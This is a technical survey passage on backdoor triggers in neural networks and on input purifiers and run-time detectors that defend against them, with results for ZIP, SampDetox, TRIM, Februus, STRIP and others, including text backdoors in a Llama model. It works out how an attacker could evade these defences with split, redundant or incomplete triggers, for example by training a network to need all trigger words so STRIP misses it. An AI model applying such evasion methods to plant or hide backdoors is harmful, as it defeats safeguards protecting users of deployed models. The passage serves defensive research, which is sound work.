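A two-by-two block of pixels shows which triggers survive blurring. If the trigger brightens one pixel by 100 units, blurring spreads this into 25 units on each of the four. If it brightens two pixels by 100 and darkens the other two by 100, the average is zero and the trigger disappears. If it brightens all four by 100, blurring changes nothing. Shi and colleagues consider the leftover term small, partly because most triggers consist of fine patterns that blurring removes. However, blurring a plain yellow square on a road sign softens its edges but leaves the middle unchanged.

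As the image becomes clearer during restoration, ZIP relies less on the blurred guide and more on the diffusion model, which can further weaken the leftover trigger. Even so, larger patches seem to survive better. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) found in *Beyond Small Patches* that after ZIP, a 3-by-3-pixel patch still worked on 5.6% of CIFAR-10 images and a 7-by-7-pixel patch on 39.1%. *BadToken* (2025), which attacks models that describe pictures, reports that patches remained recognisable after ZIP and kept most of the features that activate the backdoor.

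Stronger blurring removes more of the trigger but also more of the picture. When Shi and colleagues averaged over blocks 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, a blended trigger's success rate fell from 26.1% to 8.4% and then to 7.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from about 84% to 81% and then to 71%. The type of disturbance also matters, since converting the images to greyscale instead left the same trigger working 99.4% of the time. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to its use of the same disturbance for every kind of trigger.

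Shi and colleagues base the method on the observation that a backdoor needs an intact trigger pattern. If a network requires every piece of the trigger, damaging one piece may be enough to stop the attack. But many of the backdoors in the fragment experiments responded to half a trigger or less, so a damaged trigger can still activate them.

Leaving out pieces of the trigger would weaken it without helping the rest survive ZIP's blurring. Blurring is linear, so the blurred version of two quarters together is the sum of the blurred versions of each, and removing one quarter from the sign does nothing to preserve the other.

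In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues vary the strength of the disturbance across the image. They first applied each of ten attacks to 200 CIFAR-10 images. For every attacked image, they measured how visible the trigger was and how much random noise it took to change the network's output. A little noise was enough to disrupt the faint triggers, and only conspicuous ones withstood more.

*SampDetox* therefore works in two stages. It adds weak noise to the whole image and removes it with a diffusion model, which should eliminate faint triggers. Then it compares the result with the original, pixel by pixel. The diffusion model restores ordinary scenery well and a conspicuous trigger badly, so the pixels that changed most probably belong to the trigger. These pixels receive much stronger noise, in proportion to how much they changed, and the diffusion model restores them again. The noisy image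 after t steps is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z,

where x_0 is the image, z is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls towards zero as t increases. Yang and colleagues recommend 20 steps for the first stage and up to 120 for the second.

Each step of noise provably brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together or leaves them equally far apart. Enough noise will therefore overwhelm any trigger, but it will also overwhelm the stop sign, and the proof does not guarantee that the trigger disappears first. The second stage is essential for conspicuous triggers. One of them, SIG, still worked on 92.3% of images after the first stage and on 11.0% after both.

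This design relies on the link between visibility and resistance to noise, which Yang and colleagues established only for complete triggers. Visibility depends only on the image, but resistance to noise also depends on the network, which an attacker could train to respond strongly to any quarter of a trigger. A quarter might then survive the weak noise of the first stage yet change too little to receive strong noise in the second. A quarter of a bright yellow square is unlikely to escape this way, because the comparison works pixel by pixel and each remaining pixel is as conspicuous as before. Faint pieces with an unusually strong effect on the network would be more likely to survive.

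The disturbance can be too weak to disable even a complete trigger. In a retest on CIFAR-10, *Lite-BD* (2026) found that a patch trigger still worked on every image after ZIP and on 98.8% after *SampDetox*. The original papers on both methods had reported attack success rates below 6% for a patch trigger on the same dataset. Differences in the patch, the network or the settings could explain the discrepancy.

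*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) gives the restoration more guidance so that it loses less of the picture. A separate image-tagging model produces a list of tags for the incoming image, such as "clock" and "church", along with an embedding that records finer detail. The system then blurs the image, and a text-to-image diffusion model rebuilds it from the blurred version, the tags and the embedding. In one example, a patch made the backdoored network classify a church as a dog. The tagging model doesn't have the backdoor, and none of its tags for the attacked image referred to a dog.

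The tags and the embedding both come from the image before blurring, so information about the trigger could bypass the blur. One test, in which the trigger was a cartoon elephant blended faintly into photographs, is consistent with this. The attack succeeded 7.0% of the time when the embedding was the only extra guidance and 0.3% when the tags were. But with tags alone, the network also classified fewer of the attacked images correctly (60.2%, compared with 72.6%), so the lower success rate may only mean that the system had redrawn more of the picture.

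### Testing one region at a time

A heatmap estimates which regions matter to the network. TRIM, the system Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy propose, tests them directly by painting over a region and running the network again. It divides the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose tool for outlining objects. It skips segments that cover more than 25% of the image, since these are probably the main object or the background. For each remaining segment i, it makes a copy x̃_i of the image x in which only that segment is painted over, and compares the network's answers:

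d_i = 1 if f(x̃_i) ≠ f(x), and d_i = 0 otherwise.

TRIM flags the segments for which d_i = 1 and joins them into one mask. It then repaints the masked part of the original image and uses the network's output for the repainted image.

In one example, a patch on a stop sign makes the network output "turn left". TRIM painted over the letters of STOP and parts of the pole, one at a time, without changing the output. When it painted over the patch, the output became "stop".

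Unlike *Februus*, TRIM needs only the network's outputs, not access to its internal workings. However, it has to run many tests, since the larger images in the study had about 50 segments each. TRIM reduces the work with a cache. A separate network converts each segment into an embedding, and if a new segment closely resembles one already tested, TRIM can reuse the earlier result. After 1,000 images, about 10% of the segments in CIFAR-10 images and 28% of those in the larger images still needed repainting.

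TRIM discards very small segments before the test begins, so a trigger fragment below the minimum size would never become a candidate. The outline of a segment may also miss part of the trigger. On small images, TRIM fills the gap left by a removed segment with a weighted average of nearby pixels. If a strip of the yellow square lies just outside the outline, its pixels contribute to the average, and the repair spreads yellow back into the gap. This follows from the filling formula, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not report a case of it.

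The main assumption behind input purification is that removing one region changes the model's answer. This holds when the trigger is in a single piece, but it may fail when the trigger has spare pieces that still work after one is removed.

### From removal rates to attack success

The activation rates a(R) connect a purifier's performance to the outcome of the attack. Let S be the set of pieces the attacker shows and R the set that remains after purification. Then

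success after purification = Σ_{R ⊆ S} P(R remains | S shown) × a(R).

This follows because exactly one subset of the shown pieces remains on each image, so the probabilities of the possible subsets add up to 1. If subset R remains, the network gives the attacker's output with probability a(R). Multiplying a(R) by the probability that R remains, then adding over all subsets, gives the total probability of the attacker's output.

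The relation is theoretical, and nobody has measured all its terms for a real purifier. It treats each piece as either intact or gone, but ZIP can leave a blurred version of every piece. For ZIP, the activation rate of the blurred trigger would have to replace a(R). The relation also assumes that the repair itself doesn't affect the answer, and that the images on which R remains are typical in their response to R.

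The relation shows when an attacker gains by leaving pieces out. In the simplest case, a purifier removes either everything the attacker shows or nothing, and the trigger S survives with probability s(S). The success rate is then

a(∅) + s(S) × [a(S) − a(∅)].

A smaller trigger S′ does better than S only if s(S′) × [a(S′) − a(∅)] is greater than s(S) × [a(S) − a(∅)]. The smaller trigger has to survive purification often enough to make up for its weaker activation. In the "James Bond" experiment with Llama 3.2, one name alone raised the rate of the attacker's label about a third as much as the full name did, so a single name would have to survive purification about three times as often to be equally useful.

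With several pieces, the result depends on how many the network needs. Suppose the purifier removes each quarter of the yellow square with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Suppose also that the backdoor always works when enough quarters remain and never otherwise. The calculated success rates are:

| Quarters the network needs | One shown | Two shown | Three shown | Four shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
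| Any one | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| Any two | 0% | 1% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Any three | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |

When the attacker shows all four quarters, the purifier has a 0.9⁴ = 65.6% chance of removing them all, so at least one remains 34.4% of the time. Exactly one remains 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 29.2% of the time, and at least two remain 5.2% of the time. All four remain with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.01%.

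If a purifier removes an undivided sticker nine times out of ten, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. If the sticker is cut into quarters and the purifier removes each one independently at the same rate, the attack succeeds about 34% of the time when any one quarter is enough to trigger the backdoor, but only 0.01% of the time when the network needs all four. Training the network to require all four quarters therefore makes the backdoor harder to set off by accident but easier to defeat by purification.

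Within each row, the success rate never falls as the attacker shows more quarters, so leaving quarters out cannot help as long as the purifier removes each one equally often. If any one quarter is enough, showing one is better than showing four only if it survives more than 34.4% of the time. Its removal rate would have to drop from 90% to below 65.6% just because the other three were absent.

There is little reason to expect such a drop for most of these purifiers. If a single piece of the trigger changes the model's prediction, it is likely to be the hottest region on a heatmap, and blurring affects it the same way whether or not the other pieces are present. *SampDetox* might alter a less conspicuous trigger less, but this would help a partial trigger only if its remaining pixels are less conspicuous.

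### When one piece hides another

Real purifiers are unlikely to remove pieces independently. If a purifier still removes each quarter 90% of the time, but always removes all four or none, the attack succeeds 10% of the time, whether the network needs one quarter or four. Yu and colleagues describe this kind of failure in BDMAE, which can return an image very similar to the original, trigger included, when it doesn't find the trigger. At the other extreme, a purifier might never miss more than one quarter of the same sticker. An attack that needs only one quarter would then succeed 40% of the time, and an attack that needs two would never succeed. The removal rate per piece is therefore not enough to predict how often an attack will succeed.

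A region-by-region test can miss every piece of a trigger if any one piece is enough to change the answer. Suppose two yellow quarters are on the stop sign and either is enough to produce "speed limit". When TRIM paints over one quarter, the other still produces "speed limit". Both tests give d = 0, so TRIM flags neither quarter and the whole trigger reaches the network.

The same reasoning applies to any trigger that works when at least k of its pieces are present. If the attacker shows exactly k pieces, removing any one of them stops the backdoor, so TRIM flags them all. If the attacker shows k + 1 or more, removing one still leaves enough to activate the backdoor, so TRIM flags none. An attacker who shows less of the trigger therefore makes it easier for TRIM to find.

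This assumes that the network's response to the number of pieces is all-or-nothing and that each piece is a separate segment. If the response is graded, removing one piece might change the prediction back on only some images. Two quarters that touch might also form one segment, which TRIM would remove whole.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM can miss a weaker trigger in an image where a dominant one controls the answer, because removing the weaker one may not change that answer. They also acknowledge that it can miss pieces that interact but have no visible effect individually. They are more optimistic about a trigger made of scattered components, because removing some of them may weaken the trigger enough to change the answer. This is true when the trigger needs every component to work.

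A second round of testing would catch a weaker trigger after the dominant one was removed. But according to the TRIM paper, the system makes only one purification pass per image, because handling several triggers in turn would take longer. It relies on its cache instead. Once TRIM has identified the dominant trigger, it can recognise that trigger in later images and concentrate on the other segments.

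But the cache also stores segments that passed the test. If two quarters hide each other, TRIM records both as harmless. A later image might contain only one of them, and a fresh test would expose it because nothing else supports the false answer. However, TRIM could skip that test because of the cached result. The description of the cache implies this, but the study does not test it.

Painting over segments in pairs would expose two trigger pieces that are each sufficient to activate the Trojan, but an image with 52 segments has 1,326 pairs to test. Testing pairs would still miss a trigger with three such pieces. Painting over two regions at once is also more likely to change the answer on a clean image, and that change would look like evidence of a trigger.

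A heatmap has an advantage here because GradCAM measures a region's influence without removing anything. Two identical quarters should therefore both appear hot, even if either would be enough to trigger the attack. Purifiers that alter the whole image also act on both quarters at once. Do and colleagues compare the network's answers before and after this kind of filtering and reject the image if they differ. The duplicate quarter doesn't defeat this check if the filter destroys both. But if enough of the trigger survives, both answers are "speed limit" and the image passes as clean.

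## How well does purification remove split, multiple and incomplete triggers?

Almost every published test of an image purifier uses the whole trigger. Some researchers split the trigger but include all the pieces, and others train a network to respond to several triggers, but hardly anyone has tested an attack that leaves out part of the trigger. A low attack success rate in these tests could mean either that the purifier removed every piece or that it removed only a piece the attack needed to work.

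### The early results from *Februus*

Doan and colleagues first tested *Februus* on triggers that were complete and in one piece. They used a flower on CIFAR-10 photographs and Belgian road signs, a Post-it note on German road signs, and small additions such as a flag badge in photographs of people. Without a defence, every trigger worked on 100% of images. With *Februus*, the attack success rate was 0.25% on CIFAR-10, 0.12% on the Belgian signs, and zero on the German signs and the photographs of people. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points in all four cases.

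On both sets of road signs, the network classified purified attack images slightly more accurately than purified clean ones (96.6% compared with 95.1% for the German signs). A likely reason is that *Februus* cuts out the hottest region of the image, which is the sticker on an attacked sign but part of the sign itself on a clean one.

Purification cut the split trigger's attack success rate from 100% to 0.32%, and the network recognised 91.4% of the purified faces. The trigger in the published example has two pieces, both in the picture, so the result shows only that *Februus* can find and repaint two regions in one pass.

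Doan and colleagues also do not report how often each piece worked alone. When Walmer and colleagues trained networks on two keys to answer questions about pictures, the networks often relied on one key and ignored the other. If the face-recognition network did the same, removing the piece it relied on would have been enough to stop the attack, and the 0.32% would be little evidence about the other piece.

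Another experiment used two separate triggers with the same target. One tenth of the training images carried a Vietnamese flag badge and another tenth a British one, so a person wearing either could impersonate the target. *Februus* reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.01%, while accuracy on clean faces fell from 91.9% to 90.6%. This resembles an any-piece trigger of which the attacker shows one piece, except that the network had learned each flag as a complete trigger. The experiment did not test a person wearing both flags, which is harder to purify because missing either flag would let the attack through.

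### Triggers scattered across the image

*Februus* gave weaker results in later tests on other networks. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared several earlier defences, including *Februus*, with BDMAE, their own purifier, which masks suspicious regions and fills them in. They replaced GradCAM in *Februus* with two newer heatmap methods, XGradCAM and GradCAM++, to suit more complex networks, so their results are for a modified version of *Februus*.

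Even complete, ordinary patches often still worked after purification. On German road signs, they worked on 38.0% of images with XGradCAM and 14.6% with GradCAM++, compared with 98.6% without a defence. On faces, clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to about 65%, whereas Doan and colleagues had measured almost no loss on faces from the same collection. The two experiments used different heatmap methods, networks and selections of faces, any of which could explain the difference.

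For a split trigger, Sun and colleagues put a small checkerboard in each of the four corners of the image and showed all four. Without a defence, this attack worked on 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images. The XGradCAM version of *Februus* reduced that to 33.9% and kept clean accuracy at 92.6%. The GradCAM++ version reduced it to 10.4%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.3%. Both success rates were far higher than the 0.32% in the original two-piece test.

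The same four checkerboards defeated PatchCleanser, a defence that covers rectangular parts of the image and compares the network's predictions. On German road signs, the attack worked 94.7% of the time without a defence, 99.9% with the standard version of PatchCleanser and 94.0% with a modified one. Sun and colleagues point out that PatchCleanser is designed for triggers that one small rectangle can cover. Covering one corner leaves the other three checkerboards visible. If the network had needed all four, covering one would have changed its prediction and exposed the attack. The result suggests that this network responded to incomplete triggers, and that the spare checkerboards protected the attack, as predicted in the last section for region-by-region tests.

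Splitting does not always help the attacker, because the pattern on each piece also matters. A weak blur reduced the success rate of the four-corner attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.7%, and the network classified 92.3% of the attacked images correctly. The light and dark squares probably cancelled out, as in the earlier two-by-two example. A weak setting of ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the border, left the attack working 98.6% of the time.

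BDMAE also worked against the checkerboards, and the network classified about 93% of the attacked German signs correctly. BDMAE repeatedly hides a random three quarters of the image and compares the network's predictions, so it can hide several pieces of a trigger at once. This gives it an advantage over methods that cover one region at a time.

BDMAE was less effective against the input-aware attack, which draws a different set of coloured curves and shapes on every image, often in several fragments. Without a defence, the trigger worked on more than 98% of images. After purification with the smaller of two restoration models, it still worked on 10.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 21.4% of German traffic signs. With the larger model, the figures were 13.0% and 27.4%.

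In one picture from this experiment, the trigger was a red line and a blue line drawn on a photograph of a dog. BDMAE removed only the red line, but the network classified the purified image correctly because the residual trigger was too weak to set off the backdoor. Sun and colleagues warn, however, that a model may give the attacker's answer when parts of a complex trigger remain. They do not report how many of the successful attacks involved partly removed triggers and how many involved triggers that BDMAE missed entirely.

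### Two triggers at once

The most direct recent evidence on multiple triggers comes from tests of TRIM, which paints over one segment at a time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy put two separate triggers in the same CIFAR-10 image and compared TRIM with the defences ShrinkPad, ZIP and FLARE, which identifies suspicious inputs.

Adding a second trigger made the attack much more successful against ShrinkPad and ZIP, the two defences that alter the whole image. After ShrinkPad, a single 3-by-3-pixel patch worked on 7.4% of images and the pair of triggers on 38.5%. After ZIP, the figures were 5.6% and 19.8%. The figures hardly changed for FLARE (12.1% and 11.5%) or TRIM (3.3% and 3.5%). TRIM also had the highest clean accuracy of the four defences in the two-trigger test, at 84.1%, compared with 89.7% for the undefended network.

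The number of triggers may not be the cause of these increases, because the single-patch and two-trigger results come from different networks and the second trigger may have been harder to remove. Another type of single patch, designed to survive physical changes such as rotation, still worked on 23.7% of CIFAR-10 images after ZIP, a higher rate than for the pair.

TRIM's 3.5% is surprisingly low. TRIM relies on changes in the answer when part of the input is removed, but if two triggers are each sufficient for the same answer, removing one should change nothing. The tested triggers therefore probably did not each produce the same answer on their own. In one alternative, illustrated by a road-sign example in the paper, a yellow square alone changes a 30 km/h limit to 50, while the square and a second patch together change it to 80. Removing one of two such triggers can change the answer even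 if the other still works.

In the paper's main description, TRIM joins all flagged regions and repaints them together, but in an appendix it removes only the first trigger it finds. If the appendix describes the tested system, either the remaining trigger must usually have been ineffective or the success rate must have counted only one trigger's target. In either case, the measured score would not carry over to two triggers that each work alone. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy present the score as a result for one configuration and give no guarantee for triggers that interact.

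They also tested a distributed trigger, whose pieces lie in different places. TRIM reduced its success rate from 88.2% to 2.0%, with clean accuracy falling from 86.5% to 84.6%. FLARE reduced the success rate to 7.2%, ZIP to 18.2% and ShrinkPad to 19.6%. The paper does not give the number of pieces in each test image or the effect of each piece alone. If the backdoor needed most of the pieces to work, TRIM could have disabled it without finding them all, which would partly explain the 2.0% figure.

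TRIM did worst on the input-aware attack, which still worked on 16.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 98.1% without a defence. Because the trigger differs from image to image, TRIM can rarely recognise it from earlier images. BDMAE's results on input-aware triggers were in a similar range, although the networks and settings differed. Both systems had more trouble with triggers that change from image to image than with fixed triggers that appear in several places.

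### Newer purifiers and complete triggers

Other recent purifiers score well but have been tested only on complete triggers. Yu and colleagues tested *SemPurify* on image classifiers with five attacks. Two used small patches, one blended random noise into the image, one blended in a cartoon, and one slightly warped the image. None of the tests removed part of a trigger or split it into pieces.

*SemPurify* reduced the average success rate of the five attacks from 99.9% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10, from 99.8% to 2.4% on German road signs, and from 89.9% to 3.2% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Some of the five other purifiers in the comparison reduced attack success to similar levels but damaged the images far more. On the road signs, *SampDetox* reduced the average success rate to 5.3%, but the network then classified only 51.9% of clean signs correctly, compared with 98.1% without purification.

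DataElixir, which tries to purify only the images it flags as suspicious, preserved clean signs much better, with 94.8% classified correctly. On attacked signs, however, its low attack success rate did not mean accurate classification. With an ordinary patch, the network gave the attacker's label to just 2.5% of purified signs, but it classified only 41.7% correctly and gave most of the rest a wrong label other than the attacker's. With *SemPurify*, the network classified 92.8% of the same attacked signs correctly.

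BDMAE's average of 40.3% on CIFAR-10 looks poor partly because it includes 97.0% for the blended cartoon, an image-wide trigger of the kind BDMAE also missed in the ZIP study. The figure for an ordinary patch is 0.7%. The average is therefore little help in predicting how BDMAE would handle a trigger split into four small pieces.

An object detector, which finds and labels several objects in one picture, can fail in more ways than a classifier. An attacker may make it mislabel an object, miss one, or report one that isn't there. In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested all three attacks with a complete chessboard patch. Their purifier makes 45 damaged and restored copies of the picture, runs the detector on each, and keeps the objects found in enough of them.

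*ODPure* removed invented objects completely in all four combinations of detector and dataset. Mislabelling attacks still succeeded 1.5% and 2.0% of the time with YOLOv5, and 16.3% and 17.4% of the time with Faster R-CNN. The attack that makes objects disappear was the hardest to stop, with success rates between 18.9% and 28.0%. Since even a complete, one-piece patch still succeeds this often, *ODPure* would need separate tests before anyone could assume that it works on scattered pieces.

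### The missing test of incomplete triggers

No published image experiment appears to train a network on a complete trigger and then test a purifier on images containing a chosen fraction of it. A full test would vary that fraction from none to all and record the attack success rate with and without the purifier. The rate without the purifier is essential because a fragment that fails after purification may have been too weak to work anyway.

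Several existing experiments resemble tests of incomplete triggers. One tested TRIM on patches of two sizes. After purification, a 3-by-3-pixel patch worked on 3.3% of CIFAR-10 images and a 7-by-7-pixel patch on 0.6%. The undefended networks had different clean accuracies, 91.3% and 82.3%, so they were trained separately, each with its own patch as the complete trigger. The comparison shows how well TRIM finds small patches, but not whether a fragment of the larger patch would be harder to remove than the whole, or whether a network trained on all 49 pixels would respond to nine of them.

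Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also varied the minimum area of the segments TRIM considers, using 32, 64 and 128 pixels. The success rate stayed between 9.3% and 9.8%. The trigger was a complete 24-by-24-pixel patch, and its area of 576 pixels is well above all three minimums. An 11-by-11-pixel corner of the patch would cover only 121 pixels and fall below the 128-pixel minimum. The test therefore does not show how well TRIM handles fragments small enough to be discarded.

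Research on explaining network decisions has come closest to the missing experiment. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, built a test for methods that rank pixels by their influence on a network's answer, GradCAM among them. They start with an image x̃ that carries a complete trigger and find its k% most influential pixels. They then replace those pixels with the corresponding ones from the clean original x:

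x̂ = (1 − S)·x̃ + S·x,

where the mask S is 1 for the replaced pixels and 0 elsewhere. Finally, they measure how often x̂ still produces the attacker's answer and what share of the trigger the ranking found.

As k increases, less of the trigger remains, so this procedure can show how the attack success rate varies with the amount of trigger left. This is close to measuring the activation rates a(R), with the ranking method choosing which subset R remains. However, the ranking comes from an image containing the whole trigger, so the test does not show whether a heatmap would still highlight the right place if only a fragment were present. The replacement pixels also come from the clean original, which a real defender does not have. A purifier has to generate the missing pixels, and errors in them can also change the model's output.

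In both the four-corner test of PatchCleanser and the example of the dog with the blue line, the network received only part of a trigger. The remaining pieces in the four-corner test apparently kept the attack working, but the remaining blue line did not. Both results are consistent with the earlier experiments on fragments, in which the response varied greatly between models. Neither test began with an incomplete trigger, so they are better evidence about what purifiers leave behind than about what attackers might gain by showing only part of a trigger.

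### What stronger purification costs

A defender who fears scattered or incomplete triggers could remove more of every image, clean ones included.

PatchCleanser can lose a lot of accuracy when it removes even complete, ordinary patches. In CIFAR-10 tests by Sun and colleagues, the standard version kept clean accuracy at 89.9%, but the attack still succeeded 55.0% of the time. A modified version cut the attack success rate to 1.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 57.6%.

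*Februus* also loses accuracy when it has to repair a large area. Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on German road signs until it covered a quarter of the picture. *Februus* still reduced the attack success rate to 1.9%, but accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than about 14% of the image, and was 80.6% when it covered a quarter. Several small pieces would cause less damage than one large note if *Februus* removed only the pieces. Removing a wide margin around each piece, or lowering the heatmap threshold to catch the weaker ones, would increase the area it had to fill in.

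Beyond a certain point, stronger purification can raise the measured attack success rate. One setting in TRIM controls how many of the candidate regions it purifies. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied this setting on a ten-class set of larger photographs with a complete patch. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.50 reduced clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and increased the attack success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%.

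Damage to the images could explain the rise. When a network can no longer recognise an object, its output is effectively a guess, and a random guess among ten classes gives the attacker's label about one time in ten. In the earlier notation, heavy purification raises a(∅), the rate at which the attacker's label appears with no trigger present. A success rate near 10% on a ten-class task is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers also purify clean images and count how often the attacker's label appears.

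The same damage is more serious when a network has to locate many objects. Zeng and colleagues applied ZIP to an object detector and reduced the success rate of a mislabelling attack from 94.6% to 2.8%, but the detector's mean average precision, a score for both finding and labelling objects, fell from 52.8% to 30.6%. With *ODPure*, the attack success rate was 1.5% and the mean average precision was 52.0%. *ODPure* gets this result by processing 45 versions of each picture, which takes more computation.

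Processing time limits a purifier's ability to remove multiple trigger pieces. Yu and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds per image for BDMAE, 0.5 for *SemPurify*, 1.0 for ZIP and 12.2 for *SampDetox* on a data-centre graphics card. A single diffusion repair in TRIM takes about 5.9 seconds, although a simpler repair method takes 0.02. Repeating the search until it finds no more pieces would multiply these times, and the slower systems would take too long for a car approaching a junction.

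The table gives results for image classifiers. The tests used different networks and triggers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Tested by | Trigger shown | Images | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Februus* | Doan and colleagues | Complete, one piece | Faces | 100% → 0% | 91.9% → 91.8% |
| *Februus* | Doan and colleagues | Split, all pieces | Faces | 100% → 0.3% | 91.8% → 91.4% |
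| *Februus* | Doan and colleagues | One of two triggers | Faces | 100% → 0.01% | 91.9% → 90.6% |
| *Februus* with GradCAM++ | Sun and colleagues | Split, all four corners | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% → 10.4% | 94.5% → 83.3% |
| ShrinkPad | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Two triggers together | CIFAR-10 | 91.6% → 38.5% | 89.7% → 71.5% |
| ZIP | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Two triggers together | CIFAR-10 | 91.6% → 19.8% | 89.7% → 79.5% |
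| TRIM | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Two triggers together | CIFAR-10 | 91.6% → 3.5% | 89.7% → 84.1% |
| TRIM | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Distributed, number of pieces not given | CIFAR-10 | 88.2% → 2.0% | 86.5% → 84.6% |
| *SemPurify* | Yu and colleagues | Complete, average of five attacks | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 1.2% | 89.4% → 86.3% |
| None | No published test found | Incomplete, varying fraction | None | Unknown | Unknown |

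## Do run-time detectors notice an incomplete trigger?

Most run-time detectors disturb an image and check whether the network's classification changes. If the full yellow square outweighs everything else on the stop sign, the network will keep classifying the sign as "speed limit" under disturbances that would change its classification of a clean image. A quarter of the square might be strong enough to cause this error on the undisturbed image but too weak to sustain it during the test, so the detector would pass the image as clean.

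A trigger this weak also tends to fail more often, but the attacker may still gain. Suppose a fragment R succeeds on a share a(R) of inputs, and the detector misses a share m(R) of those successes. The share of attacks that get through is

a(R) × m(R).

An attacker can gain a lot by showing only part of the trigger when the detector rarely misses complete ones. If the whole square always works and the detector misses 1% of attacks, 1% get through. If a quarter of the square works 40% of the time and the detector misses 10% of those successes, 4% get through.

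### Blending the input with other images

The detector in *STRIP* (2019) copies the incoming image N times and blends each copy with a different clean image that the defender has set aside. It runs the network on all the copies and measures how uncertain the answers are. Let y_i be the probability that the network gives to class i on copy n. The entropy of that copy, and the average over all copies, are

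H_n = −Σ_i y_i · log₂ y_i and H = (1/N) · Σ_n H_n.

Entropy is zero when the network assigns all probability to one class and one bit when it splits probability evenly between two. Blending usually spreads the probability for a clean image across several classes, so a low average entropy suggests a trigger. The defender chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and sets the entropy threshold so that only that share of clean images falls below it.

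Suppose there are two classes, ten blended copies of each image and a boundary of 0.3 bits, below which STRIP rejects the image. When the network gives the classes 70% and 30%, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.08. A clean stop sign might average 0.88. With the whole yellow square, the network gives "speed limit" 99% on every copy, so the average is 0.08 and STRIP rejects the image. With a quarter of the square, the network might give "speed limit" 99% on six copies and split 70–30 on the other four. The average is then 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.40, and the image passes, although the network misclassifies the unblended original. STRIP would reject the image only if the fragment produced the 99% result on at least eight of the ten copies.

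The formula measures the network's confidence on each copy, not whether its predictions agree across copies. If the network confidently classified half the copies as "speed limit" and the rest as "stop", the entropy would be near zero and STRIP would reject the image. A trigger fragment therefore goes undetected only if the network classifies the copies with low confidence.

With complete, opaque triggers on CIFAR-10 photographs and German road signs, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 attack images in each test, even at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. When the trigger was 90% transparent, STRIP missed only 0.10% of the images, and the attack succeeded 99.93% of the time. But the researchers trained a new network for each level of transparency, so the faint pattern was the complete trigger for that network. A closer test of an incomplete trigger would be to train the network on the opaque pattern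 and then show it the faint one.

They also trained one network on ten different triggers with the same target. Each trigger worked on every image, and STRIP separated the attack images from the clean ones without error. This resembles an any-piece trigger shown one piece at a time. If a network is trained to respond fully to each piece, each piece also gives the detector a full-strength signal. A fragment of a graded trigger, such as "James" without "Bond", seems more likely to escape detection.

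### Missed inputs that still work

A missed trigger matters only if it also changes the network's answer. *STRIP* examined ten attack images that its detector had missed on a small two-layer network, and six of them no longer produced the attacker's label. This supports the view that weak triggers tend to be harmless, but the other four images still produced the attacker's label without being detected.

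Larger tests gave less reassuring results. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended STRIP to text and to spoken words, where the trigger was a burst of random noise. They also tested STRIP on a backdoored image classifier that Wang and colleagues had released with *Neural Cleanse*. The classifier's trigger worked on 97.44% of images and failed on the other 2.56%. STRIP missed 7.30% of the attack images at a false-alarm rate of 3%, so even if it missed every image on which the trigger failed, at least 4.74% of the attack images both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

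| Network | False alarms | All misses | Misses that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, raw sound | 3% | 5.30% | 3.55% |
| Speech, sound converted to a picture | 3% | 5.45% | 5.45% |
| Released image classifier | 3% | 7.30% | At least 4.74% |

About a third of the missed clips were harmless in one speech network, but practically none were in the other. All these triggers were complete, so a trigger can be strong enough to work but weak enough to escape detection even when no pieces have been removed.

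### When the detector removes part of the trigger

Blending makes little sense for text, so Gao and colleagues replaced 70% of the words in each copy with prominent words from other texts. In one experiment, the trigger was ten words at fixed positions in a 150-word consumer complaint, and an average of only three remained in each copy. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, STRIP still missed just 3.5% of attacks on one network and 0.15% on another. Since almost no copy contained the whole trigger, the low entropy suggests that both networks responded strongly to fragments of it.

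By the same reasoning, an incomplete trigger could escape detection. If the attacker includes only two of the ten words, about half the copies lose both (0.7² = 49%). With only one word, 70% of copies contain no trigger. The network might still respond to one or two words in the original complaint, but most of the copies would look like clean text.

An attacker could evade the detector even better by training the network to require all ten words. The chance that all ten survive in a given copy is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰), so even the complete trigger should pass as clean. Requiring every piece made the attack more fragile against purifiers, but it would hide the attack from this detector, which disturbs only its own copies, while the network's actual output comes from the intact original.

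These are calculations, but the measured trend is consistent with them. Gao and colleagues varied the trigger from one word to fifteen, and STRIP generally missed fewer attacks as it got longer. The attack success rate also rose, from 69.86% to 99.97%. But they trained a separate network for each length, and their miss rates include inputs on which the trigger failed. The one-word result is therefore for a complete trigger that worked poorly, and it doesn't show how STRIP responds to one word of a longer trigger.

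### Moving the suspicious region to other images

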